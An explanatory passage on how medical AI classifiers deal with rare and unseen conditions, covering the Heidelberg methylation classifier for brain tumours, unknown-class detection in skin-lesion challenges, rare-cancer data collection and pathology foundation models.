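3. A regression model with fitted constants $b$ and $\beta$ converts the raw scores into calibrated scores:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp\bigl(b_k + \sum_j \beta_{kj} r_j\bigr)}{\sum_m \exp\bigl(b_m + \sum_j \beta_{mj} r_j\bigr)}$$

4. If the highest calibrated score is at least 0.9, the tumour matches that class. Otherwise the result is "no match".

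The third step is needed because the same share of votes can be strong evidence for one class and weak evidence for another. Capper and colleagues fitted the regression to cross-validation scores, so no tree scored a sample it had trained on.

The training procedure also removes the advantage of common classes. Each tree learns from eight samples of every class, because the smallest class had only that many. A common glioblastoma therefore has no more influence on a tree than a very rare tumour, though eight samples may still not cover the variety within the rare class.

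The formula for the calibrated scores has the same form as softmax. *Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics*, the Heidelberg group's user guide, confirms that the scores over all 91 classes sum to 1. "No match" therefore means only that no class scored high enough, and it has no probability of its own. This works better than in a two-type lung classifier, likely for two reasons. The trees use different random selections of samples and sites, so they can disagree more than copies of one network, and the votes for an unfamiliar tumour can scatter over 91 classes instead of two.

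### Where the 0.9 cut-off comes from

Most cross-validation errors were confusions between closely related classes. Capper and colleagues grouped these classes into eight families and added up the scores within each, which reduced the error rate from 4.28% to 1.14%. A tumour that scores 0.55 and 0.40 for two members of a family has a family score of 0.95 and counts as a match. A score of 0.5 for one member is then enough to assign the tumour to that class.

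The cut-off that best separated correct from incorrect classifications, as measured by Youden's index, was 0.836. It kept 93.4% of the correct classifications and rejected 93.8% of the wrong ones. A cut-off of 0.958 rejected all the wrong ones but kept only 82.7% of the correct ones. Routine samples tend to score slightly lower than the carefully selected reference samples, so the researchers chose 0.9, about halfway between the two cut-offs.

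An error rate of 1.14% corresponds to only about 32 of the 2,801 samples, so the analysis of wrong classifications is based on just those 32, all of which belonged to one of the 91 classes. The cut-off was therefore derived from detecting errors among known classes, and its derivation does not show how well it detects a tumour type that has no class.

### The first 1,104 patients

Capper and colleagues next used the classifier alongside standard diagnosis on 1,155 new tumours, including many rare and difficult cases referred by other hospitals. In 51 cases the material was unsuitable, mostly because there were too few tumour cells or too little tissue. The pathologists diagnosed the rest without knowing the methylation result.

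| Result | Tumours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Match, same diagnosis as the pathologist | 838 | 75.9% |
| Match, pathologist's diagnosis later revised to agree | 129 | 11.7% |
| Match, pathologist's diagnosis retained | 10 | 0.9% |
| No match | 127 | 11.5% |

By this count, 10 of 977 matches (1.0%) were misleading. The true figure could be higher, because the researchers re-examined only the 139 cases in which the pathologist's and the classifier's diagnoses differed. They would have missed any mistake that both made.

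Later evidence from patients' outcomes supports the revised diagnoses. Sill, Schrimpf and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification*, describe 96 children's tumours that pathologists had diagnosed as high-grade gliomas. The current version of the classifier assigned 22% of them to a lower-grade class with a score of at least 0.9. In the study that supplied these cases, patients did better over a median of 2.5 years if methylation had moved their tumour from high to low grade.

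To see what the 127 unmatched tumours were, Capper and colleagues drew a map of all the reference and diagnostic samples with a method called t-SNE. It calculates for each pair of tumours a similarity $p_{ij}$ from their methylation and a closeness $q_{ij}$ from their positions on the map, then moves the points to minimise

$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The sum is smallest when tumours with similar methylation are neighbours on the map. Most matched tumours lay within the reference classes. The unmatched ones often lay at the edges or in separate places, often next to other unmatched tumours, which suggested that some belonged to types nobody had described. The ten misleading matches also tended to lie at the edges or outside the classes, so checking their distance from the reference samples might have flagged some of them despite their high scores.

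### From two unmatched girls to a new tumour class

Two unmatched tumours that were neighbours on the map came from girls. Under the microscope, both resembled a glioblastoma or an embryonal tumour, a cancer of very immature cells. The methylation array also shows where a tumour has gained or lost DNA, and it showed many extra copies of the same short piece of chromosome 6 in both tumours. This piece contains five genes, including *PLAGL1*. None of the other reference or diagnostic tumours had this change.

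Two cases are too few to define a disease, but the classifier's free website had begun to collect more. Hospitals upload methylation data, get a result, and can agree to share the data for research. In *Amplification of the PLAG-family genes—PLAGL1 and PLAGL2—is a key feature*, Keck, Sill and colleagues (2022) mapped more than 90,000 tumours from this and other sources. They found 46 that clustered together, apart from every reference class. Most had extra copies of *PLAGL1* or a related gene, *PLAGL2*. The researchers named the type "CNS embryonal tumor with PLAGL amplification".

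Pathologists had originally given these tumours many different diagnoses. *PLAG1 fusions extend the spectrum of PLAG(L)-altered CNS tumors* lists sarcoma, medulloblastoma, glioneuronal tumour and high-grade glioma among them. An image classifier trained on those diagnoses would have learned the same inconsistent labels. Grouping the cases also revealed a possible treatment, because Keck and colleagues found that the tumours strongly activate *RET*, a gene that existing drugs target in other cancers. A 2025 follow-up, *PLAG1 fusions define a third subtype of CNS embryonal tumor*, adds tumours with fusions of a third gene in the family. The current Heidelberg classifier has a class for embryonal tumours of this family, so a tumour that was a "no match" in 2018 can now get a specific diagnosis.

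A single hospital could hardly have found this class. Sill and colleagues studied 14 rare subclasses and estimated that, with 1,236 new tumours a month, it would take 2.9 years to find ten more cases of a typical subclass. That is about one case in 4,300 tumours. The University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf profiled 1,481 tumours in four years. At that rate, it would see such a case about once every 12 years and need more than a century to collect ten.

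Sill and colleagues report that the number of new classes has levelled off, and they consider it unlikely that clearly distinct types remain undiscovered. But the levelling off may reflect the size of the database. A type that makes up 1 in 50,000 tumours would have only about three cases among the 160,000 profiles that users have analysed, too few to form a convincing group. The researchers acknowledge that low- and middle-income countries are also under-represented.

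Tumours can group together on a map because of differences between laboratories or in sample quality, so researchers also compare their mutations, appearance under the microscope and clinical course before calling the group a disease. Each class in the current classifier has an evidence grade, from "a" for types identical to WHO types to "d" for classes based on the map alone. Two groups of childhood high-grade glioma are still graded "d".

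### The current version

Version 12.8, which Sill and colleagues published online in December 2025, has 184 subclasses, including control tissues, and a reference set of 7,495 samples. It arranges the subclasses in four levels, from subclass to "superfamily", and adds up scores at each level. The cut-off is still 0.9, but it now applies to the family score. A tumour can match a family even if the classifier cannot determine its subclass, so the doctor gets a useful partial answer instead of "no match". The makers have offered the classifier as a diagnostic tool since 2022, according to BioRN (2025), a regional life science network.

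In cross-validation, the classifier chose the right subclass for 95% of samples. Balanced accuracy, normally the average of sensitivity and specificity, was above 0.75 for every subclass and above 0.9 for 175 of the 184. This measure can make performance on a rare subclass look better than it is, because with so many subclasses specificity is almost automatically close to 1. A balanced accuracy of 0.75 therefore means that the classifier recognises only about half of the subclass's cases. Most errors were between subclasses of the same family, where they rarely affect treatment.

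Sill and colleagues also compared version 12.8 with version 11, from 2018, on 97,213 tumours that had a subclass score of at least 0.7 with version 12.8. Version 11 gave only 82% of them a score that high. The set included training data for version 12.8 and excluded tumours that neither version could place, so the comparison shows only how many of version 11's failures the new version resolved.

Independent results are more modest. *Use of DNA Methylation Profiling as a Molecular Classification Tool* (2025) tested version 12.8 on tumours from 182 children in a middle-income country. The classifier labelled 19 as control tissue. Of the other 163, 135 (82.8%) matched a family with a score of 0.9 or above, and about a sixth had no match. *DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours* (2022), an earlier population-based study of 240 children,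 used version 11 with a lower cut-off of 0.84, and 78% matched. The difference between the two results does not measure the improvement between versions, because the patients and cut-offs also differed.

The arrays are expensive, which keeps the method out of many hospitals. *Hetairos is a histology-based artificial intelligence model* (2026) describes a network that predicts 102 of the molecular subtypes from ordinary slides. Its developers trained it on 6,115 slides with methylation-based labels and tested it on 4,645 tumours from ten outside cohorts. Methylation could give image classifiers much better labels for rare tumours, but only where tumours that differ in methylation also look different on a slide.

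### Common tumours with no match

A "no match" can also come from a common tumour in a poor sample. At each site, the array measures the share of DNA copies that carry a methyl group, and a sample always contains some healthy cells. If a fraction $\pi$ of the DNA comes from the tumour, the measured value is

$$m = \pi\, m_{\text{tumour}} + (1-\pi)\, m_{\text{healthy}}$$

If a site has a value of 0.9 in a certain tumour and 0.1 in healthy brain, a sample with 70% tumour DNA gives 0.66 and one with 20% gives 0.26. A tree that separates two classes at 0.5 would put these two samples of the same tumour on different sides. Capper and colleagues took their reference samples from areas with at least 70% tumour cells, so a diluted sample can differ from these at thousands of sites.

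*Unclassifiable CNS tumors in DNA methylation-based classification* (Drexler, Brembach and colleagues, 2024) examined this in the 1,481 Hamburg tumours. With version 11, 260 (17.6%) scored below 0.84, and 69 of these (4.7% of the total) scored below 0.3. These 69 samples contained less tumour tissue on average. They also came more often from younger patients, and from tumours that had returned after radiotherapy, which changes the tissue, than samples that scored between 0.3 and 0.84.

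Under the microscope, 22 of the 69 were glioblastomas and 6 were astrocytomas with a mutation in the *IDH* gene, a fairly common glioma in adults. At least 28 of the 69 (41%) were therefore not rare tumours. In the larger comparison by Sill and colleagues, version 12.8 placed roughly 17,500 tumours that version 11 could not, and nearly a quarter of these were also glioblastomas or *IDH*-mutant astrocytomas.

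Using a newer version of the classifier does not solve the problem of poor samples. When Drexler and colleagues ran the 69 tumours through version 12.8, it suggested a diagnosis for 46, but only 6 scored above 0.84. Small samples are a particular problem. *Methylation profiling and alternative classification approaches* (2026) used version 11 on 232 needle biopsies, mostly of gliomas, and only 56% scored above 0.9.

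### Rare tumours with a confident match

The opposite error, a wrong match, is more dangerous because nothing prompts a second look. *SNUH methylation classifier for CNS tumors* (2025) reports that glioblastomas with the *FGFR3-TACC3* gene fusion often match ganglioglioma. Ganglioglioma usually grows slowly, so a doctor who trusted this match could treat an aggressive cancer too lightly. *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors* (2026) compared the Heidelberg classifier with one from the US National Institutes of Health on samples from 96 children. The two usually agreed, but both occasionally gave high-confidence labels to tissue that was not a tumour. Agreement between two classifiers therefore doesn't prove that a diagnosis is correct, as with the ensembles on lobular cancer.

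A calibrated score cannot show that a tumour's type is missing from the reference classes, because calibration assumes that the tumour belongs to one of them. A low error rate among all matches can also hide these mistaken matches, as in other cases of hidden stratification. Researchers could measure how common they are by taking tumours of the types added since 2018 and counting how many version 11 had matched to an older class with a score above 0.9.

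### What the pathologist does next

After a "no match", the pathologist first checks the sample. If it contained few tumour cells, testing an area with more of them may give a clear answer. Scores below the cut-off can also help. The website's standard report lists every class with a score above 0.3, and *Methylation Profiling in Diffuse Gliomas*, a 2022 review, argues that a score slightly under the threshold is often informative. A glioblastoma score of 0.87 that fits the microscope image is much stronger evidence for a diagnosis than a highest score of 0.2.

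Even when no class fits, the array's copy-number data may show a typical gain or loss. Pathologists can then stain for particular proteins and sequence the tumour's genes. The Seoul group combines these results with the patient's age, scans and history before it makes a diagnosis. Pathologists can also compare the tumour with others on a map of reference tumours. Drexler and colleagues placed 23 unmatched gliomas on such a map, and 18 lay near a known tumour subtype. The other five lay among control tissue, which again suggests too little tumour in the sample. If the tumour still fits nothing, its data can go to the shared database, where it may become part of a new class if similar cases are added.

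These checks take time that some patients do not have. In Hamburg, the median time from surgery to a treatment decision was 17 days for tumours that scored below 0.3 and 9 days for those between 0.3 and 0.84. Patients with glioblastoma in the lowest group started further treatment after a median of 38.5 days, about ten days later than the others. They lived for a median of 12 months, compared with 16 months for those with a clear match. The delay may not explain the shorter survival, since tumours that are hard to classify may also be harder to treat. Drexler and colleagues still advise doctors to plan treatment as early as possible when surgical and microscopic findings point to glioblastoma.

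## Skin lesions: training a classifier to recognise the unknown

The Heidelberg classifier has no class for unfamiliar tumours and returns "no match" when every known class scores low. Developers can instead add an "unknown" class and train the classifier to recognise it using examples from outside the known classes. Researchers have tried this on photographs of skin, which have a very large number of possible diagnoses. In one dataset from remote dermatology consultations, the 26 most common conditions made up about 80% of cases, and hundreds of rarer ones made up the rest.

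### The unknown class in the ISIC 2019 challenge

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) keeps a public archive of skin images and runs competitions on them. In 2019 it gave participants 25,331 training images of eight lesion types: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis (a precancerous patch of sun-damaged skin), moles, benign keratoses, dermatofibromas and vascular lesions. All were dermoscopic, meaning they were taken through a magnifying device that suppresses reflections from the skin. The test set had 8,238 images. According to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, 2,047 of them belonged to a ninth class, "unknown", which had no training images.

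Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, analysed the entries of 64 teams. To detect unknown lesions, some teams used the entropy of their classifier's scores, some let the classifier reject all eight known classes, and others collected their own examples of unknown lesions. *Analysis of skin lesion images with deep learning* (2021) describes one entry and reports that training on such examples worked better than setting a threshold on the scores.

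The winners also used examples, collecting 353 images of healthy skin, warts, cysts and other benign changes from the web (Gessert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2020, *Skin lesion classification using ensembles of multi-resolution EfficientNets with meta data*). They hoped their ensemble would assign anything outside the eight main types to this broad group. The table compares its results on the unknown class with those on four of the known classes.

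| Class | AUROC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.928 | 59.4% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 0.949 | 72.1% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 0.938 | 43.8% |
| Dermatofibroma | 0.979 | 57.8% |
| Unknown | 0.775 | 0.3% |

A sensitivity of 0.3% is about 6 of the 2,047 unknown images. Combalia and colleagues report a higher figure for the best algorithm, 1.6% or about 33 images, probably because they counted each image under its highest-scoring class instead of applying a fixed threshold.

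The AUROC of 0.775 suggests that the decisions did not use all the information in the scores. If the scores of known and unknown lesions followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 10% of the known lesions would have caught about 42% of the unknown ones. But the challenge gave the teams no unknown images for setting such a threshold.

The networks may also have learned to recognise web images rather than unfamiliar lesions. In a second version, Gessert and colleagues added each patient's age, sex and lesion site, which the web images lacked. During training, they deleted a tenth of these entries at random so that the networks would not treat missing data as a sign of the unknown class. The AUROC for that class fell to 0.612, and the team concluded that the networks had still learned to associate missing data with it.

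The 25 best algorithms recognised 11% of the unknown images on average and labelled only about 3% of the known lesions "unknown", so the label was somewhat informative. Combalia and colleagues call the 11% similar to chance because there were nine classes, but a classifier that guessed at random would also have labelled 11% of the known lesions "unknown". In a separate comparison, 18 dermatologists recognised 26% of the unknown images, all the algorithms together 6%, and the top three only 1%. The ranking gave teams little reason to improve this, because it averaged sensitivity over the nine classes, so the unknown class made up a quarter of the images but only a ninth of the score.

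The top 25 algorithms labelled 47% of the unknown images as cancer, most often basal cell carcinoma. Since the unknown class consisted mainly of scars and benign inflammation, these errors would probably lead to unnecessary biopsies. The challenge shows that classifiers rarely recognise unfamiliar skin conditions, but it did not test rare cancers. Some later work avoids the problem. For example, *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* left all 2,047 unknown images out of its test because its classifier has only the eight known classes.

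### Learning from some rare conditions to detect others

Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, took their unknown examples from the same clinics as the known ones. Their 14,427 cases came from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, and each had up to six photographs that medical assistants took with ordinary digital cameras. The 26 conditions with at least 100 cases counted as common. The researchers split the other 199, some with only a single case, into three groups with no condition in common:

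- 68 conditions (1,111 cases) for training
- 66 conditions (1,082 cases) for adjusting the settings and choosing the best version of each network
- 65 conditions (937 cases) for the final test, alongside 1,192 cases of common conditions

Every rare condition in the test was therefore new to the networks.

The simplest design would put all rare training cases in one "reject" class. That class would have to cover abscesses, tattoos and angiosarcoma (a cancer of blood vessels), which look nothing alike. Roy and colleagues instead gave each of the 68 conditions its own output, for a total of 94 with the common ones. The score for "unknown" is the sum of the softmax scores of the rare conditions:

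$$p_{\text{out}} = \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{rare}} p_c$$

The "hierarchical" loss has one term for the exact condition $y$ and one for the broader group:

$$L = -\log p_y - \lambda \log p_{\text{group}}$$

Here $p_{\text{group}}$ is $p_{\text{out}}$ for a rare case and $1 - p_{\text{out}}$ for a common one. Suppose a network gives a training case of angiosarcoma a score of 0.2 for angiosarcoma, 0.5 for the other rare conditions together and 0.3 for the common ones. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 1.65. If the score for the other rare conditions fell to 0.1 and the score for the common ones rose to 0.7, the loss would be 1.73. The second term lowers the loss when the network classes a rare case as rare, even if it doesn't identify the condition. A case of a condition absent from the training data might score only 0.03 on each of 20 rare outputs, but these add up to an unknown score of 0.6.

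Roy and Ren add in a blog post about the work, *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn’t Know?* (2022), that this worked better than first sorting cases into common and rare and then naming the condition. The table compares the main methods.

| Method | AUROC for new rare conditions | Common cases flagged at 95% detection | Accuracy on common cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, softmax score | 0.721 | 81.3% | 69.1% |
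| Outlier exposure | 0.729 | 81.0% | 68.2% |
| One reject class | 0.756 | 72.3% | 72.8% |
| 68 rare classes, no group term | 0.783 | 72.9% | 75.6% |
| 68 rare classes with group term | 0.794 | 65.9% | 74.0% |
| Ensemble of five networks with group term | 0.830 | 61.4% | 76.3% |

Outlier exposure here means training the classifier to spread its scores evenly over the common classes on rare cases. The version for stomach and colon biopsies used tissue from other organs as the outliers instead. Most of the improvement came from separate classes for the rare conditions. The group term helped only when its weight $\lambda$ was small. At $\lambda = 1$, the AUROC fell to 0.713 and accuracy on common cases to 50.5%.

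Roy and colleagues chose the ensemble from 40 networks with different pretraining and loss functions. The best group of five included some networks pretrained on everyday photographs and others pretrained partly on unlabelled skin images. It scored 0.830, compared with 0.816 for five networks of the stronger type alone, which supports the idea that an ensemble needs variety. Many of the unlabelled images came from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand, so the pretraining may have included some of the rare cancers, without their diagnoses.

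Even the ensemble would send most patients to a doctor if it had to catch nearly all rare conditions. If 200 of 1,000 patients had rare conditions, a threshold that catches 95% of rare cases would flag 190 of them, along with about 491 patients with common conditions.

### How much rare data the detector needs

The researchers also trained networks on fewer of the 68 rare conditions. The AUROC was 0.721 for the plain classifier, 0.731 with 17 rare conditions in training, 0.774 with 34, 0.787 with 51 and 0.794 with all 68. Training on some rare conditions therefore helped to detect others, but the first 17, with 230 cases, barely improved on the plain classifier.

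Roy and colleagues see no plateau and expect more rare data to bring further gains. That is possible, but the last 17 conditions added only 0.007, less than the typical variation between training runs. The number of cases also rose with the number of conditions, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

The researchers also used the second group of rare conditions during development, to choose the best version of every network, including the plain classifier. In total, they had used 2,193 cases of 134 rare conditions before the final test. This approach doesn't need examples of every rare condition, but it works only if developers have already collected many.

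### The cost of wrong decisions

Missing a rare condition and flagging a case unnecessarily do different amounts of harm, so Roy and colleagues assigned a penalty to each decision, and a dermatologist reviewed the penalties.

| True condition | Classifier names a common condition | Classifier flags the case |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 if correct, 1 if wrong | 0.5 |
| Rare | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a case has a probability $q$ of being rare, and the classifier names a common condition correctly with probability $a$. Flagging then has the lower expected cost if

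$$q > 1 - \frac{1}{a + 0.5}$$

With the ensemble's accuracy of 76.3%, the classifier should flag a case once the probability of a rare condition exceeds about 21%.

At every threshold, the ensemble had a lower penalty than a simpler ensemble with one reject class. Its penalty was lowest at the threshold where it caught 92% of the rare cases. But the scoring rules give only a small penalty for flagging, and 44% of the test cases were rare, so the test favours flagging many cases. Flagging every test case would give a penalty of 596, compared with about 1,220 for flagging none. If only 20% of cases were rare, these two policies would have almost the same penalty, and the best threshold would flag fewer cases and miss more rare ones.

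Every wrong label also has the same cost. Mistaking a sarcoma for a cyst counts as much as mistaking psoriasis for eczema, so a threshold that minimises the total cost may not be the safest one for cancer.

### Rare cancers among the unknown conditions

Very few of the rare conditions were cancers. The training group included angiosarcoma and cancers that had spread to the skin, and the second group included cutaneous T-cell lymphoma. The test group had two definite cancers, Kaposi's sarcoma and dermatofibrosarcoma protuberans (a cancer of the deeper skin). It also had "adnexal neoplasm", a category of hair follicle and gland tumours that can be benign or malignant. Merkel cell carcinoma was in none of the three groups.

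Roy and colleagues did not report detection rates for single conditions, so it is unknown whether the ensemble caught these cancers as often as benign conditions. The closest evidence is the AUROC for conditions grouped by their worst outcome without treatment, which was 0.892 for high-risk conditions, 0.814 for medium-risk ones and 0.833 for low-risk ones. The higher figure for high-risk conditions is encouraging, but that group had only 64 cases, so the margin of error is about 0.05 either way. The group also included conditions other than cancer that can kill or cause permanent harm.

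Unusual forms of a common cancer pose a different problem, because the right label exists. Most melanomas are brown or black, but amelanotic melanomas have little or no pigment. In the ISIC challenge, the top 25 algorithms correctly labelled 71% of pigmented melanomas but only 46% of non-pigmented ones. They labelled 27% of the non-pigmented melanomas as basal cell carcinoma, which would still prompt treatment, though perhaps with less urgency. About 15% got a benign or precancerous label. Only 7% were labelled "unknown", so the extra class flagged few of the melanomas that the algorithms misclassified.

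*Digital Dermatology*, a review, recommends including amelanotic and other unusual melanomas in training. There is little evidence on how often classifiers miss them. *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images* lists one amelanotic melanoma among 38 melanomas that a network missed in close-up photographs, but the list does not show how many amelanotic melanomas the network recognised.

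Rare cancers are still scarce in newer datasets. *JI-ADF* (2026) used 4,192 lesions for training from MILK10k, a recent collection of paired close-up and dermoscopic images. Of these, 2,017 were basal cell carcinomas and only 7 were "other malignant" growths, the category that would include Merkel cell carcinoma.

Models are also still poor at detecting unfamiliar skin images. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.857 on two skin datasets, with false positive rates of 74% and 56%.

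Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, compared five uncertainty methods on a test set of 5,920 ISIC images. Sending the most uncertain 20% to a doctor would have cut a deep ensemble's error rate from 7.4% on all images to 2.5% on the rest, because the referred images contained about 73% of the errors. But on the images that nearly all the methods misread, entropy fell and overconfidence was highest. As with lobular cancer, agreement between methods did not protect against misleading images. The researchers did not test unfamiliar conditions, so a clinic that sees rare cancers may get worse results.

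### Differences by skin tone

An image can also be unfamiliar because of the patient's skin tone. *CAMEO* (2026) found that 37% of a test set of dark-skinned patients fell outside the range of its training images, which mostly showed light skin. Disease stage explained part of this, because the training images mostly showed early, flat lesions. A flag based on distance could therefore send many patients with darker skin to a doctor whether or not their condition is rare.

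Unfamiliar diseases may still affect accuracy more than skin tone does. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026), the balanced accuracy of a network trained on skin cancer images fell from 0.62 to 0.21 on unfamiliar conditions. The gap between skin tones for the same disease was 0.10 to 0.18, and accuracy was not consistently lower for either lighter or darker skin.

Roy and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.943 for detecting new rare conditions on the two darkest of six skin types, compared with 0.829 on the two lightest, but the first figure comes from only 28 common and 18 rare cases. Koole and colleagues found lower uncertainty on darker skin. They warn against reading this as good performance, because their test set had only three to six malignant lesions for each of the fourth and fifth skin types and effectively none for the darkest.

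## Collecting rare cases, and using uncertainty to find them

Flagging a case sends it to a doctor but doesn't change the classifier. If a network misreads a rare sarcoma and a flag catches the mistake, the network will misread the next such sarcoma too, and that mistake will also have to be flagged. Training the network on more examples of the subtype can correct the error. Developers also need examples to set thresholds for the subtype and to measure how often the classifier misses it.

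### How many cases a rare subtype requires

To collect 100 examples of a subtype that makes up 1 in 1,000 cases, developers need 100,000 cases on average, and about 117,000 for a 95% chance of reaching 100. A hospital that diagnoses 5,000 cancers a year would take 20 years to reach 100,000 cases, while 40 such hospitals with a shared archive would take six months.

For some cancers, even a national archive is too small. If every hospital in Japan contributed, collecting 100 examples of metaplastic breast carcinoma would take about three months, since the country has roughly 416 new patients a year. Collecting 100 examples of pulmonary blastoma, which has fewer than ten patients a year, would take more than a decade.

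Dividing a hundred examples between training, calibration and testing also leaves few for each. With a 60/20/20 split, the calibration set is barely large enough for a conformal error rate of 5%, and a classifier that recognised all 20 test cases could still have a true sensitivity of only 86%.

Even a large hospital can have many slides of one cancer subtype and very few of another. He, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,232 slides of four childhood cancers from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai for *Boosting Pathology Foundation Models via Few-shot Prompt-tuning for Rare Cancer Subtyping*. Of the 439 slides of hepatoblastoma, a liver cancer, 178 showed the most common subtype and only 10 the rarest. Of the 238 slides of medulloblastoma, a brain tumour, 11 showed the large-cell or anaplastic subtype.

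Cancer registries cover patients across a whole country, but they can help train a classifier only if they link each diagnosis to a scanned slide. Pooling slides also introduces differences between laboratories. In a test on 14 types of soft tissue tumour, *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* found that even the best foundation models lost 6–10% in accuracy on slides stained at several institutions. Adding a few such slides to the training set greatly reduced the loss. If all the rare slides in an archive came from one specialist centre, a classifier could learn to recognise that centre's stain instead of the tumour. Each laboratory should therefore contribute common cases as well as rare ones.

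### PanCAM: rare cancers without rare training data

A detector with a broad label, such as "metastasis", may need no examples of rare cancers. *Artificial intelligence-based pathological model for pan-cancer lymph node metastasis detection* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2026) tested this with a lymph node detector called PanCAM. The study covers 153,985 lymph nodes from 9,256 patients at 17 Chinese hospitals, with nine common and 24 rare cancers. The training slides came from 1,303 patients at one hospital, all with common cancers, so they included none of the 24 rare cancers.

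PanCAM had a sensitivity of 98% for metastases of rare cancers, both in archived cases and in a prospective test. Its sensitivity for all cancers ranged across hospitals from 97% to 100% in the archived cases and from 93% to 100% in the prospective test. It also found metastases that pathologists had missed in 120 patients from the archived cases and 21 from the prospective test.

This is stronger evidence on absent cancers than the earlier lymph node experiments, but it is weak for any single cancer. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity on rare cancers runs from 95% to 100%. A standard interval that wide is consistent with two to four misses among roughly 130 to 230 cases with metastases, or about five to ten cases per rare cancer. All the misses could be from one cancer that PanCAM usually fails to detect. Sensitivity also doesn't measure false alarms, which determine how much work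 the detector saves.

The variety of cancers in the training set probably explains part of the result. Thagaard and colleagues trained their detectors only on breast cancer, and those detectors did much worse on colon cancer. Training on nine cancers exposes a detector to many more ways a tumour can differ from a lymph node. The two studies used different networks and units, so the comparison is only suggestive.

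### What foundation models add

Foundation models can learn from even more varied tissue. In *A foundation model for clinical-grade computational pathology and rare cancers detection*, Vorontsov, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Virchow on about 1.5 million slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. They used its features to build a detector for cancers of many organs, and tested it on nine common and seven rare types.

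With Virchow's features, the AUROC was 0.950 for all cancers and 0.937 for the rare ones. Two rare types were much harder, at 0.875 for cervical cancer and 0.841 for bone cancer. With features from CTransPath, an older and smaller model, the AUROC was 0.907 overall, 0.753 for cervical cancer and 0.728 for bone cancer. Virchow's AUROC was more than 0.11 higher for the two hardest types, compared with 0.043 higher overall. Better pretraining narrowed the gap for these cancers, although the two models also differ in size and training method.

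In the newest comparison, performance improved again, but the gap between rare cancers and cancers overall narrowed little further. *End-to-end multimodal pathology foundation model with clinical dialogue* (Vorontsov, Shaikovski and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM2, which builds on Virchow's successor, Virchow2, and learned from 2.3 million slides and their pathology reports. Its AUROC was 0.967 overall and 0.957 on the rare types. If the two test sets are comparable, the share of misordered pairs fell by about a third in both groups, from 5.0% to 3.3% overall and from 6.3% to 4.3% for rare cancers.

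Frozen sections, the quick slides that pathologists read during surgery, gave similar results. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues pretrained a model on more than 80,000 of them and trained a detector on 1,573 slides from six parts of the body (*A clinical-grade universal foundation model for intraoperative pathology*, 2025). On seven rare tumour types, the AUROC ranged from 0.963 to 0.993 across four cohorts, compared with 0.916 to 0.992 for Virchow2. All the models did somewhat worse on parts of the body missing from the detector's training.

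These tests provide less evidence about rare subtypes than the word "rare" suggests, because the Virchow and PRISM2 teams grouped cancers by organ. A metaplastic breast carcinoma, for example, counts as breast cancer, which is common. Most rare cancers are also counted as common types under this grouping, because they occur in organs where cancer is common.

The Virchow team separately tested its detector on rare variants. It did better than Paige Breast, a commercial product, on several of them, including two forms of metaplastic carcinoma, although it had trained on only 1,626 labelled breast samples, compared with 44,588 for the product. It also detected lymphoma in lymph nodes and prostate tissue, and did better than the specialised product on two of four lymphoma types, although neither had trained to detect lymphoma. The tests included few cases, and the company behind the products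 also developed Virchow. Still, the results suggest that training on a variety of organs can matter more than training on a large number of ordinary breast cancers.

*Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* supports this. On tasks about the appearance of tissue, performance rose with the number of patients (correlation 0.73) and tissue sites (0.74) in the pretraining data. Most of the paper's other correlations between performance and the size or diversity of the pretraining data were not statistically significant.

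### Detecting a tumour and naming it

The gap is much wider when a model has to name the subtype. A study by He and colleagues used vision-language models, which learn from captioned images and can match a slide to the written name of a tumour. On 30 types of brain tumour, the best model's balanced accuracy was about 0.41 with no example slides and 0.679 with ten slides per type.

The best average was 0.551 on the childhood cancers, with three to five subtypes each, and 0.820 on ovarian cancer, with five. Scarcity is only one possible reason for the difference. Several of the childhood subtypes contain different combinations of the same tissues, which makes them hard to separate however many slides there are. *ALICE* (2026) reports even lower balanced accuracies, from 0.13 to 0.22, for a simple linear classifier that used the models' features to identify fine subtypes of rare childhood tumours.

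PRISM2 also had trouble naming subtypes. Its developers asked it to choose among 20 types of invasive breast cancer and scored its answers on the eight types with at least ten cases. On a scale where random answers score 0 and perfect ones score 1, it scored 0.519. Mucinous and adenoid cystic carcinoma, both uncommon, scored 0.994, while ordinary ductal carcinoma scored 0.557 and lobular carcinoma 0.276. When the choice was only between ductal and lobular, the score was 0.933. A subtype with a distinctive appearance can therefore be easier to name than a common one with many similar-looking subtypes.

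### Three corrections for scarce classes

Developers who cannot get more slides can make the existing ones count for more. Suppose there are $K$ classes and $N$ training images, of which $n_k$ belong to class $k$. Resampling changes how often training uses each image. It draws image $i$, with label $y_i$, with probability

$$\Pr(i) = \frac{1}{K\,n_{y_i}}$$

so that all classes appear equally often. Loss reweighting leaves the draws alone and multiplies each image's loss instead:

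$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{N}{K\,n_{y_i}}\bigl(-\log p_{y_i}\bigr)$$

If a dataset has two classes and 10,000 images, and only 10 images belong to the rare class, each rare image gets a weight of 500 and each common image gets a weight of about 0.5. The two methods have the same average effect on the loss.

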